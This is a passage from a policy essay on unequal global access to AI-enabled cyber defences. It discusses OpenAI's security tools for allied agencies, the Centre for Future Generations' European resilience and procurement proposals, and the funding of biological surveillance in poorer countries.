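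The same inequality exists between countries. OpenAI says it has given its security tools to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Ukraine, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, among others. Other countries sometimes benefit indirectly. The Polish agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer's fixes protect any owner who installs them. But the Polish agency is unlikely to examine the software that runs an African country's tax system.

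Help often comes after an attack. In 2022, criminals disrupted so many of Costa Rica's public services that its president declared a national emergency. The following year, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences. Some of that money would probably have done more good if it had been spent before the attack.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes that Europe spend on defence and on alternatives to foreign AI at the same time. The centre, a Brussels think tank, points out that European funding goes mostly to computing and model training, and comparatively little to resilience. It recommends subsidies for security training and tools for smaller firms. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to undergo AI security assessments, but would get subsidised access to approved tools. National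 agencies would track AI-related incidents and share what they learnt across borders, using the OECD's common reporting format.

The centre also proposes that AI security institutes, advised by biosecurity and infrastructure specialists, set the risk thresholds that determine how openly a developer may release a model. This would give the institutes more influence than they have now, although a threshold would need legal force to bind a reluctant developer.

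The second part of the centre's plan would direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement towards European open-weight developers, without making agencies buy open models where closed ones are clearly better. This could reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, but a hospital that buys a European model is no safer unless somebody uses it to find and repair the hospital's weaknesses. If money is short, the subsidies for smaller firms and infrastructure operators should come first, since they reduce the damage from misuse of any country's models.

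Rich countries have an even stronger reason to pay for biological defences abroad, because an outbreak that starts where nobody sequences sewage or swabs can reach other continents before anyone recognises it. Paying for a laboratory in a poorer country therefore also gives the donor an earlier warning. Covid-19 vaccines were slow to reach low-income countries, where about one in ten people had received a first dose by the end of 2021.
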